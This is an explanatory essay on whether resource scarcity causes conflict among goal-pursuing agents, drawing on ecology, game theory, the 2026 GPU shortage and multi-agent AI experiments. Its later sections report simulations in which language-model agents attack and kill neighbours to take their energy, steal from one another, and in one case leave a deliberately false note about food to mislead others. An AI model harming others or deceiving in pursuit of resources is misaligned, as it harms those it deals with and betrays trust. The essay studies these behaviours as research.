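# Resource competition and scarcity as causes of conflict among goal-pursuing agents

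## What resources, scarcity and conflict are

Agents compete for a resource when they draw on the same limited supply, so that one agent's gain leaves less for the rest. Ecologists study this competition among plants and animals, economists among firms, political scientists among states, and computer scientists among programs that share machines. Some writers in each field have held the old idea that agents fight because there is not enough to go round. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "resource", "scarcity" and "conflict" mean, and people use most of these words loosely.

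A *goal-pursuing agent* is anything that selects actions because they bring about some outcome. Animals, people, firms, states and programs can all be agents, and an agent doesn't need feelings. A *resource*, defined broadly here, is anything an agent can use to reach its goal. *Ontological Foundations of Competition*, by Sales, Porello and colleagues, compares how ecologists, manufacturers and business strategists use the word and concludes that a thing becomes a resource only when an agent needs control of it to reach a goal. The thing may be an object, a quality, a relationship or another agent.

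### Three jobs and twelve hours

Three programs, A, B and C, share a machine that runs one job at a time and is available from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. A's job takes 4 hours, B's takes 5 and C's takes 6. A job that is unfinished at 6 a.m. is worth nothing to anyone. Any two jobs fit into the 12 hours, since the longest two take 11 hours together, but all three take 15 hours, so they cannot all finish.

This is *scarcity*, meaning that the agents' combined demand for a resource exceeds the supply. Sales and colleagues express its severity as demand divided by supply, here 15/12, or 1.25. They also warn against confusing scarcity with rareness. The machine could be the only one of its model in the world and still have hours to spare if hardly anybody wanted it, while a very common machine is scarce whenever demand exceeds supply. Any two of the agents could get all the hours they want. The shortage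 arises only when all three want the machine, so A can't point to either B or C as the one in the way.

The scarce resource is time on the machine before the six o'clock deadline, rather than the machine itself. Without the deadline, the jobs could run one after another until nine in the morning, and every agent would finish.

*Local scarcity* is a shortage in one place that supply from elsewhere could relieve. For example, if a machine next door has four free hours, A can move there and leave the first machine to B and C. Three free hours would not be enough, even though the shortfall is only three hours, because the smallest job takes four. If every machine the agents could reach is full until morning, the scarcity is *global*, and no outside supply can relieve it.

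*Initial scarcity* exists from the start, as when all three jobs are waiting at six in the evening. *Emergent scarcity* develops later, through use, growth in demand or a new rule. For example, only A and B might have jobs at six, with C arriving at eight. Or the machine might be free for 15 hours, exactly enough for the three jobs, until an administrator reserves three hours a night for backups. The backups create a shortage even though demand has not grown and no hardware has failed.

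### Kinds of resource

An hour on this machine is a *rival resource* because an hour that A uses is one hour fewer for B and C. The machine's manual is not rival, since all three can read it at once. A shared resource's *capacity* is the number of requests it can serve in one period. This machine can finish two of these jobs a night, so its capacity is two. If the free time fell from twelve hours to six, any one job would still fit, but no two would. The night would then be an *indivisible resource*, which only one agent can have because having only part of it is useless or impossible. If A used four of the six hours, the remaining two would be too few for B's or C's job.

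If the machine were replaced with a prepaid account of computing hours, and all three agents had the password, the account would be a *common-pool resource*. This is a shared stock that is hard to keep agents from using, and each unit one agent takes is no longer available to the others. Nobody could lock C out, and every agent would have a reason to use hours early, before they ran out.

Rules can create resources. If the administrator of the original machine announces "first come, first served", the first two places in the queue, previously worthless, become worth having. The choice of rule also becomes worth influencing. A and B run under "shortest job first", while B and C run under "longest job first". B gets its hours either way, so it has no stake in the choice, but A and C have good reason to lobby the administrator.

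Agents can be resources too. Suppose a fourth agent, D, has no job tonight but controls five spare hours on a machine elsewhere. If D lets A or B use them, the other two jobs fit on the first machine and the shortage ends. D's consent is valuable to all three, so D can ask for something in return.

For these agents, getting machine hours is an *instrumental goal*, one that an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. A might be translating a book and C modelling the weather, but both want the same hours, which is why some writers argue that almost any goal calls for resources.

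### Competition without a fight

Agents are in *competition* when one's gain of a resource reduces what another can get, whether or not either knows it. Sales and colleagues give the example of John and Mary, who compete when they apply for the same single post, even if neither has heard of the other. A, B and C could likewise submit jobs all year without learning that anyone else uses the machine. *Conflict* is action by one agent meant to stop, displace or harm another agent that stands in its way. C is competing if it submits its job early, but it is in conflict with A if it cancels A's job to free the hours.

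Much of the literature uses "conflict" more broadly. Sales and colleagues, for example, say that two goals conflict whenever progress towards one sets back the other. Asking whether competition leads to conflict requires the narrower definition, because under the broader one competition is already a kind of conflict.

Ecologists also distinguish two kinds of competition, using terms that go back to the Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson, who worked with blowflies in the 1950s. In *scramble competition*, all the competitors draw on the supply, and each gets less as their number grows. If a piece of meat is too small, for example, all the maggots on it may end up too underfed to mature. In *contest competition*, the winner takes what it needs and excludes the rest. The kind of competition affects how many jobs the machine finishes. If it runs all three jobs side by side in equal shares,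 each has had 4 hours by morning. A finishes just in time, B and C fail, and eight of the twelve hours are wasted. If the first agent to log in can lock the machine until its job is done, two jobs finish. Contest competition can still be peaceful, because a lock shuts others out without being aimed at any of them.

Suppose, though, that A and C start cancelling each other's jobs, and by morning neither has finished. They disagree about who should go without, but both would prefer an agreed order, with a fair chance of a place in it, to a night of cancellations. This is a *mixed-motive situation*, in which the agents' interests are partly opposed and partly shared, so that all can lose by fighting. C could offer A first place tomorrow in return for standing aside tonight, and both would gain if A can accept a day's delay. But by tomorrow C will have its result and no reason to keep the promise.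 A foresees this and refuses. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

Engineers have designed agents that bargain in this way. In *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999) described programs that settle conflicts over resources or interdependent tasks by exchanging commitments. An agent can promise to do a task, to start it no earlier than a set time, to finish it by a deadline, or to leave a resource alone for an interval. Penalties discourage agents from backing out. No schedule can fit 15 hours of work into 12, however, and when no schedule satisfies the agents, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the agents renegotiate their goals.

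### Means and ends

A, B and C clash over means. Their goals are compatible, and a second machine would let all three succeed. If A instead had to publish a certain file and B had to keep it secret, they would clash over ends, and extra machine hours wouldn't help because A could succeed only if B failed.

Castelfranchi's *Conflict Ontology* (2000) explains hostility and aggression in terms of relations of competition, and Sales and colleagues credit him with dividing conflicts between goals into logical and practical ones. Two goals conflict logically if achieving one rules out the other in any state of the world, and practically if only the present state of the world prevents achieving both. John and Mary's conflict is practical, because it would end if the company hired two people. Sales and colleagues base competition only on practical conflicts, so in principle more supply or less demand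 can always end it.

### The shortage of computing power in 2026

As on the overbooked night, demand exceeded supply in the AI industry in 2026, this time for computing power. Developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that come largely from Nvidia, and rent many of them by the hour. Earlier in the boom, even a small company could rent a cluster without a long commitment. Then people began handing long tasks to AI agents, which use far more computation than chat does. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported in April that traffic through OpenAI's programming interface had grown from 6 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March. Supply could not grow as fast because data centres take a long time to build, and one cloud company's chief executive said that others had already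 reserved the available electric power through 2026.

The scarcity was therefore emergent, and for some months it extended across much of the world. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that one broker's technology chief searched for spare chips from Manila to rural America, where one promising data centre was in what looked like an old chicken coop.

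Rising rents reflect the shortage of AI chips, though the figures vary by chip, contract and source. The price of an hour on a chip from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to The Decoder's spring figures. Hindustan Times reports that one-year contracts for the older H100 rose 60% in a year. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for increases of 35% for the H100 since January and 160% for the H200. Chips normally lose value with age, yet even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

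Providers allocated scarce computing capacity partly by price and partly by rationing. GitHub capped the use of its coding assistant, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adjusted its session limits and temporarily doubled allowances in off-peak hours. The off-peak offer makes sense if capacity runs short at busy times, much as the three agents were short only of hours before morning. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products.

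The chip shortage led to disputes inside firms over allocation. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Google were fiercely divided over which projects deserved chips, and that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrode the formal process for projects he thought important. Noam Shazeer, a researcher Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. The account of Brin comes from unnamed insiders, and the timing of Shazeer's departure does not prove that he left over chips.

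The shortage led at least one pair of rival firms to cooperate. Anthropic competes with Elon Musk's AI business, and Musk had criticised Anthropic in public. But in May Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing power from his company SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic needed the capacity to serve its customers reliably, and Musk had it to rent out. Meta considered giving Anthropic chips and decided against it for the time being, which is competition rather than conflict. Brin's interventions may be the closest the episode came to conflict, because they moved computing power away from other people's projects, though probably as a side effect.

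The shortage itself created some of the demand, because firms that feared running out signed for more capacity than they needed. In the autumn, the US government tightened its rules on Chinese firms' access to advanced chips, and data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers tried to sell their computing hours to American ones instead. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, using one startup's index, puts the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 at $4.55 a year earlier, $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

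How far the shortage eased is unclear. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports one unnamed executive's claim that some multi-year rents fell by 30 to 40% within weeks. The hourly rent of one Blackwell chip fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. By December, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, some AI companies were reselling capacity they regretted renting, while the main price indices stayed fairly steady. Those indices draw mostly on smaller cloud companies and provide little information about the giant companies that account for most of the demand.

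### A strong and a weak form of the claim

Thinkers have linked conflict to scarcity for centuries, though seldom as its only cause. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrels: competition, distrust (which he called "diffidence") and glory. David Hume argued a century later that rules of property make sense only under moderate scarcity, because people don't need them when goods are plentiful and won't keep them when in extreme want. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes that only one side could win. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Around 1970, Henri Tajfel sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as a supposed preference for one painter over another, and let them award small sums of money to others. In these minimal-group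 experiments, the boys favoured their own group even though the groups had never competed for anything. Because favouritism is much milder than fighting, Tajfel's result is stronger evidence that people take sides without scarcity than that they fight without it.

The strong form of the claim is that scarcity is necessary and sufficient for conflict, so agents fight whenever something is scarce and only then. The weak form is that scarcity sets agents' interests against each other, but other conditions determine whether they fight.

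The claim that scarcity is sufficient for conflict is easier to dispute than the claim that it is necessary. Agents that don't know about each other cannot act against each other, however scarce the resource. Campos, Martinho and Paiva (2013), who modelled conflict for virtual characters in *Conflict Inside Out*, argue that conflict requires interdependence but that interdependence is not enough. A conflict can stay latent permanently, and it becomes open only once a party has noticed it, felt it and met some further trigger. They also hold that there is no conflict without emotion, which fits people and game characters better than scheduling software. Much of the sequence still applies without emotion, since even a program has to detect that another agent is in its way before it can act against that agent.

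Whether conflict requires scarcity is harder to judge. Sales and colleagues give the case of Dylan, who wants to date Hailey, and Hailey's mother Claire, who is against it. Dylan and Claire are in conflict, but unlike Dylan and a second suitor, they do not want the same scarce thing. Agents can also fight over a shortage that does not exist. For example, if C wrongly believes that the machine is full, it may cancel A's job unnecessarily.

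A good test of whether scarcity causes a conflict is whether more of the scarce thing would let every agent reach its goal. More machine hours would do that for A, B and C, but no extra resource would do it for Claire and Dylan. A defender of the strong form could reply that Claire and Dylan both want control over whom Hailey dates, and that control is scarce. But anyone can redescribe two opposed goals as competition for control of the outcome, so if that counted as scarcity, no case could count against the claim.

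## Learning agents that gather apples and hunt prey

In a simulated world, researchers can change the amount of food, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agents fight more or less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind did this with two small video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt the same prey. Gathering has since become a standard test of whether learning agents fight over food.

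### Gathering

The world is a grid, and a game lasts 1,000 steps. At each step an agent can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam straight ahead, or stand still. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple regrows after a fixed delay. Two hits from the beam "tag" a player, removing it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging doesn't change either player's score, so an agent that cares only about points can gain from shooting only by having the apples to itself for a while.

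The agents learned whether to fight or share by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Each agent had its own *deep Q-network*, a neural network that takes in the part of the grid the agent can see and predicts how many points will eventually follow from each of the eight actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It then adjusts that prediction towards the points it has just received plus 99% of its highest prediction for the next step. Because of this 99%, called the *discount factor*, an apple 25 steps away counts for about 78% of an apple now.

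At the start of training, the agents act at random, so they learn by accident what happens after a hit. Over 40 million steps, an agent can learn to fire a beam that earns no reward itself if it tends to collect more apples afterward.

Each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings and doesn't model the other's goals or learning. Tagging a rival is still conflict in the narrow sense, because an agent fires when it predicts that it will get more apples with the rival gone.

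### When tagging pays

Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to regrow and how long a tagged player stayed out. For each combination they trained a pair of agents and measured *beam use*, the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Beam use includes misses, so it measures attempts to tag.

The agents mostly gathered side by side when apples regrew quickly and time-outs were short, but they fired their beams much more when apples regrew slowly and a tag kept the rival away for long. The differences appeared early in training, and if an agent's beam use changed with further training, it nearly always increased.

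It is less clear whether high aggression required both scarce apples and long time-outs. The paper's main text describes highly aggressive agents wherever either condition held, but the caption to the results attributes the aggression to their combination. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account for general readers, mentions only the scarcity.

An example with invented numbers shows why both scarcity and the length of a rival's absence should matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps, and tagging the rival takes 20 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing. If the orchard grows 20 apples per 100 steps, each agent picks its 10 with or without the other, so an attack only wastes time. If it grows 16, each agent gets 8 if neither attacks and could get 10 alone. The attacker loses 1.6 apples while tagging and then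 gains 2 per 100 steps alone, so it comes out ahead only if the rival stays away for more than 80 steps. If the orchard grows 10, each agent gets 5 if neither attacks and could get all 10 alone, so the attacker comes out ahead after 20 steps. But a rival that returns after 10 steps is not worth tagging, however scarce the apples are.

These calculations ignore the chance that the rival shoots first, but they fit one finding. When apples were very plentiful, even the agents most inclined to tag did not learn to do it. Leibo and colleagues explain that the apples regrew faster than one agent could pick them, so removing the other agent brought no gain.

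Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, were more aggressive. They tagged more often, probably because the only reward from tagging comes from apples collected afterwards. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience tagged less often. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

The scarcity in Gathering is initial, because the researchers set the regrowth time before play begins, and global, because no apples arrive from outside. Because the researchers controlled the supply, the experiment is better evidence that scarcity causes fighting than a comparison of hungry and well-fed wild animals would be. But they also gave the agents a beam to use as a weapon, and without it scarce apples would have led only to scramble competition, with each agent collecting less.

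### Turning trained agents into a payoff table

In a *social dilemma*, agents do best as a group by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets three years. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent.

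Game theorists label the four payoffs in such a game with letters. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the payoff when both *defect*, or refuse to cooperate. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, for sucker. For Leibo and colleagues, a game is a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
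- R > S, so cooperating with a cooperator is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

Their standard examples differ in the reason to defect:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
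| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

In Gathering, an agent cooperates or defects through how it plays over hundreds of steps, not through a single move, so the researchers built the payoff table from trained agents. They used agents trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long time-outs as defectors. They drew pairs from the two pools, had them play each other at each setting of the game, and averaged the points until the four payoffs settled.

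At some settings the payoffs did not form a social dilemma. Where they did, most had the form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agents had both greed and fear as reasons to defect. Greed is a reason because an agent that tags a peaceful rival can take all the apples. Fear is a reason because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone in the orchard, whereas two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, which gives each of them some. An agent under attack therefore collects more apples by fighting back than by staying peaceful. Two peaceful agents collect more than two aggressive ones, but the game gives them no way to agree not to attack each other.

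### Hawks and doves

Biologists have a simpler and more general model of fights over food, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle contests by display instead of injuring each other. In the *hawk–dove model*, two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury means a loss of C. A dove displays but runs away if the other animal attacks.

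When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets the prize, worth V, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves split it and get V/2 each. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk's expected payoff from a meeting is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The two are equal when p = V/C. If hawks are rarer than this, they do better than doves and their share grows. If they are more common, they injure each other so often that they do worse than doves, and their share falls. The share of hawks therefore settles at V/C. If V is at least as large as C, hawks never do worse than doves, and everyone ends up fighting.

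As food grows short, the same meal becomes more valuable to a hungry animal. With C fixed at 10, the model gives these results as V rises from 2 to 8:

| Value of the prize (V) | Share of hawks | Meetings that become fights | Average gain per animal | Gain if all were doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 60% | 36% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 8 | 80% | 64% | 0.8 | 4 |

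The prize is worth four times as much in the table's last row as in its first, but the average animal gains no more from it, because injuries cancel out all of the increase. When V is 10, every meeting is a fight and the average gain is zero.

The model fits the weak form of the claim about scarcity better than the strong one. Scarcity makes fighting more common, but how common also depends on how severe injuries are, and a few hawks remain even when food is plentiful. A convention can also prevent fights altogether. If each animal is ready to fight when it already holds the prize and retreats when the other does, the two never fight, and neither gains by breaking the rule as long as V is below C. Speckled wood butterflies appear to settle contests this way.

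The hawk–dove payoffs have the same ranking as those of the Prisoner's Dilemma when V is above C, and the same ranking as those of Chicken when V is below C. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering therefore resemble the case where V is above C and everyone fights. But a higher C makes fighting rarer in the hawk–dove model, while longer time-outs in Gathering went with more shooting. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict-cost", although only the victim bears it. The attacker gains from a longer time-out because more apples are left while the rival is away. An injury in the hawk–dove model gives the winner no such gain, since the winner gets V however badly the loser is hurt.

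### Wolfpack and the useful partner

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a set distance, the *capture radius*, receives points, and receives more if both wolves are within it. The rule is based on the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass that a lone wolf might lose to scavengers.

In the hunting game, the other agent is a resource because its presence at a capture raises the reward. A wolf therefore does better to find its partner than to get rid of it. The researchers varied the capture radius and the size of the reward for a joint capture compared with a lone one, and measured the average number of wolves present at a capture. With a wider radius or a larger joint reward, the wolves learned to hunt together more often. They either met first and then went after the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for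 the other before closing in.

Wolves take time to meet and wait for each other, so hunting together is worthwhile only if the extra reward makes up for the delay. If a lone hunt takes 50 steps and a joint hunt takes 75, for example, a joint capture must earn each wolf more than 1.5 times as much as a lone capture. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables for Wolfpack formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

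An agent can be both a rival and a useful partner. Suppose a carcass has 20 kilograms of meat and a lone wolf can eat 8 before scavengers take the rest. Two wolves can guard the whole carcass and eat 10 each. The meat is still a rival resource, but both eat more than they would alone. If a lone wolf could protect and eat 12 kilograms, it would do better without the partner. In Wolfpack, the wolves don't have to divide the meat because each wolf present gets the full joint reward, which makes cooperation easier than it would be with a real carcass.

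### What larger networks learned

The researchers also trained agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour. In Gathering, these agents were more aggressive at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, they hunted alone less often and cooperated more.

Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each skill is to learn. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to tag that player it must line up a shot at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires the wolves to coordinate. Agents with larger networks used the harder skill more in each game, so greater ability made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

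One could not have predicted this result from a payoff table, because both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas and a table lists what each way of playing earns but not how hard it is to learn. Leibo and colleagues give this as the main reason to study whole games as well as tables. The amount of food alone does not determine how much agents fight, since agents facing the same shortage fought less when their networks were smaller.

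It is unclear how far these results apply to more thoughtful agents. In their account for general readers, Leibo and colleagues compare the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. But their technical paper describes the agents' rationality as limited, because neither reasons about how the other is learning, and suggests that they represent habitual rather than deliberate behaviour. Agents that could foresee retaliation might fight less, or might attack first.

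### Later work with Gathering

The original agents learned without any plan for dealing with different kinds of rival. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, designed an agent that adjusts its cooperation to its rival's. They trained a selfish policy and a cooperative one, training the cooperative policy by counting the other player's points as part of the agent's own reward. Mixing the two in different proportions gave policies with any degree of cooperation in between. A second network estimated how cooperative the rival was from its recent moves, and the agent then cooperated slightly more than the estimate.

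Two of these agents came to cooperate with each other, and an agent could defend itself against a rival that tried to exploit it. Reciprocity can therefore prevent conflict without adding more apples. But Wang and colleagues had to design the agents to reciprocate, and self-interested learners do not necessarily discover reciprocity themselves.

Later papers sometimes use the name "Gathering" for a different game. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), for example, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, so heavy picking reduces future supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a twelve-player game with this kind of regrowth, in which agents stopped tagging while apples were plentiful and resumed once apples became scarce.

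In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to each write a program controlling all ten players in the original kind of Gathering, where apples return on a fixed timer. After each trial the model received the results and revised its program, three times in all. In one condition it received only the average number of points per player. In the other it also received measures of efficiency, equality, how long the apples lasted and how peaceful the players were. The instructions in both conditions were to maximise points.

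One of the programs Gallego published, written with only the average score as a guide, gave each player a strip of the map but also contained detailed rules for combat. Players fired at any rival they could remove with one more hit, chased wounded rivals up to eight squares away and fled when one more hit would remove them. Another program, written with the extra measures, assigned each square to the player who could reach it soonest, and its players never fired.

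Total harvests were very similar whether the model was given only the score or the extra measures as well, although Gallego argues that combat wastes moves that players could use to collect apples. Gemini's players together collected an average of 4.58 apples per step with only the score and 4.59 with the extra measures. The map had about 120 places where apples grew, and each could produce one every 25 steps, so no program could collect more than about 4.8 per step. Sonnet's averages were 3.47 and 3.53, and its results with the extra measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58. The examples show that the models could write both peaceful and violent programs, but the harvests are weak evidence that the extra measures made the players more productive.

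A second study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), added an AI coding agent that rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to the program-writing model. In a four-player version of Gathering, all four runs ended with the players collecting about 2.5 apples per step, in nearly equal shares, although the coding agent's only target was the total. In another game, Cleanup, some players must take on the burden of cleaning a river so that apples can grow for everyone. The shares in that game became nearly equal only when the coding agent's target was the score of the worst-off player. The players in Gathering all start in the same position, so dividing the orchard efficiently tends to divide it fairly too.

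In both studies one program controlled every player. As Gallego acknowledges, this turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, because the program's task is to do well for the whole group. The results show that players can divide a limited supply of apples peacefully and profitably, but not that agents working for different owners would keep to the division. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each language-model agent its own score in an orchard that could run out, and every team eventually picked all the apples.

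### What two players cannot show

A table of four payoffs is enough to identify a social dilemma between two players, but with more players the payoff from each choice depends on how many of the others cooperate. Guo and colleagues use a many-player definition in which fear means that defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating when few of the others cooperate, and greed means that it has a higher payoff when many do.

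Larger groups also include bystanders, who may gain from other agents' fights. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a game in which nine agents claim territory and can attack one another. In one scenario, a newcomer joins eight aggressive residents and often does best by waiting for a battle, then taking the land of the agents that were knocked out. An attacker in Gathering has the orchard to itself after a successful tag, but in a larger group, bystanders may take much of the gain, which weakens the reason to attack.

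The residents' aggression also had a cause other than a shortage of land. They received no extra reward for attacking, but training alongside agents that did made them fairly aggressive. How much agents fight can therefore depend on which agents they trained with, as well as on how scarce resources are.

Gathering also leaves out many of the ways people avoid fights. The players cannot talk, trade apples, promise to hold fire, appeal to an authority or leave for another orchard. But they also cannot remove each other permanently, because a tagged player always comes back. Permanent removal would act like an extremely long time-out. In the simple orchard calculation, it would bring a net gain in apples whenever they were at all scarce, provided that enough of the game was left and there was no risk of being shot first.

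## Language-model agents in worlds with little food

The agents in Gathering learned to shoot because shooting usually got them more apples. Agents built on *language models*, programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing, don't need this practice. Researchers describe a situation to the model in words, ask it for an action, carry out that action in a simulation and describe the result. The model doesn't change during the experiment, so if an agent attacks a hungry neighbour, its tendency to do so comes from the model's earlier training or from the researchers' description. Recent experiments have tested how such agents treat each other when food, or something that serves as food, runs short.

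### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, modelled their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs gather sugar. The world is a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 1 to send a message, and it gains 50 by stepping onto a food source. An agent with 150 units can reproduce, and one that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. The agents' instructions listed these rules but set no goal, not even survival.

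In the harshest trial, the researchers placed two agents side by side, with 20 units of energy each, on a grid where food never appeared. Each agent could survive for 20 steps standing still or 10 steps walking, and killing the other early could nearly double that time. Without food, an attack could only postpone death. But the standard instructions mentioned food sources on the grid, so an agent had reason to think that a longer search might succeed.

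The researchers ran the trial with eight models. They then repeated it with one added sentence in the instructions telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in the "game" version | Shared energy | Shared energy in the "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
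| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

Some attackers explained themselves to their victims. One apologised and said it needed energy to survive, and another added "No hard feelings." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both starved.

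Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran with each model, but the number was probably six. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations they give for sharing also fit six trials. On that assumption, GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six, and in one out of six when the instructions included an extra sentence mentioning a game. If that sentence had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Results of zero attacks are uncertain too, since a model that attacks in a third of its trials has about a 9% chance of completing six without an attack. The difference between models is better supported, because the five that never attacked would have had 60 trials between them, six each with each version of the instructions. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced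 them.

The trial is weak evidence that scarcity caused the attacks, because the researchers did not run the same two-agent trial with food. They also ran larger populations, of up to 60 agents, in worlds where food grew back, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked there too. GPT-4o did so while sharing a good deal of energy. Starvation was therefore not necessary for an attack, though it may have made one more likely.

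An agent could also attack without using up its move. At each step, it had to choose one move and could then name a victim in a separate, optional line of its reply. The instructions listed no energy loss for attacking.

### Theft among agents that can leave notes

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world with a less drastic form of aggression, stealing energy. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each, and none can live longer than 100 steps. They all run on the same version of DeepSeek's R1 language model. In each step an agent takes one action, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour, stealing it or reproducing, so an agent that steals can't also move towards food in that step. The agents can also leave written notes for others to find, edit or destroy.

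The researchers gave most of the agents personality traits, including how honest and dominant they were, partly to offset commercial language models' tendency to cooperate. A second language model then labelled the agents' actions from the logs. Conflict, deception, killing and claims to territory were rare. Altruistic acts occurred in every version of the world and often outnumbered purely selfish ones.

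One early quarrel ended without a winner. An agent called being11 took energy from being14, which took some back and warned that it would defend itself. Being11 wrote a note recording the thefts, then went north to look for food, an option that agents in Gathering did not have.

Another agent left a note falsely reporting little food in the south. Its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep the others away and have a clear path.

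In most versions of the world, food was scarce and concentrated in patches. In one version, it was plentiful and evenly spread, and the labelling model counted 0.093 aggressive acts or patterns per agent, the second-highest rate of any version. The highest rate, 0.12, was in a version where food was scarce and agents could not read each other's notes. When the labelling model examined whole communities instead of individuals, the version with plentiful food ranked first for both aggression and displays of dominance. One agent there took 20 units from another and announced that it was continuing to assert dominance in the area.

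The agents with plentiful food also received a record of their last 20 steps, while those in the standard world received only the latest one. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because another version combined the longer record with scarce food and had less aggression. But the two versions differed in how evenly the food was spread and in how much there was. Each version had only five runs, and the populations with plentiful food died out after 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard world.

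*TerraLingua* attributes the pattern to the value of cooperation. Under moderate scarcity, agents gain from sharing food locations and planning who will gather the food, whereas agents with plenty of food can defend an area instead. Consistent with this, agents in the plentiful world met often, but the share of their dealings that stayed within a community was about 26% lower than in the standard world. Readable notes seem to have mattered at least as much as food, since altruism was low and aggression was highest where agents lacked them.

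### When food is worth guarding

Biologists have a reason to expect that fighting will not rise steadily as food runs short. Jerram Brown proposed in 1964 that an animal should guard food only if it gains more than it loses by doing so, a principle known as *economic defendability*. The gain is the extra food it gets by keeping others out. The losses include energy used in chases, lost time and the risk of injury. The hawk–dove model includes only injury among these losses.

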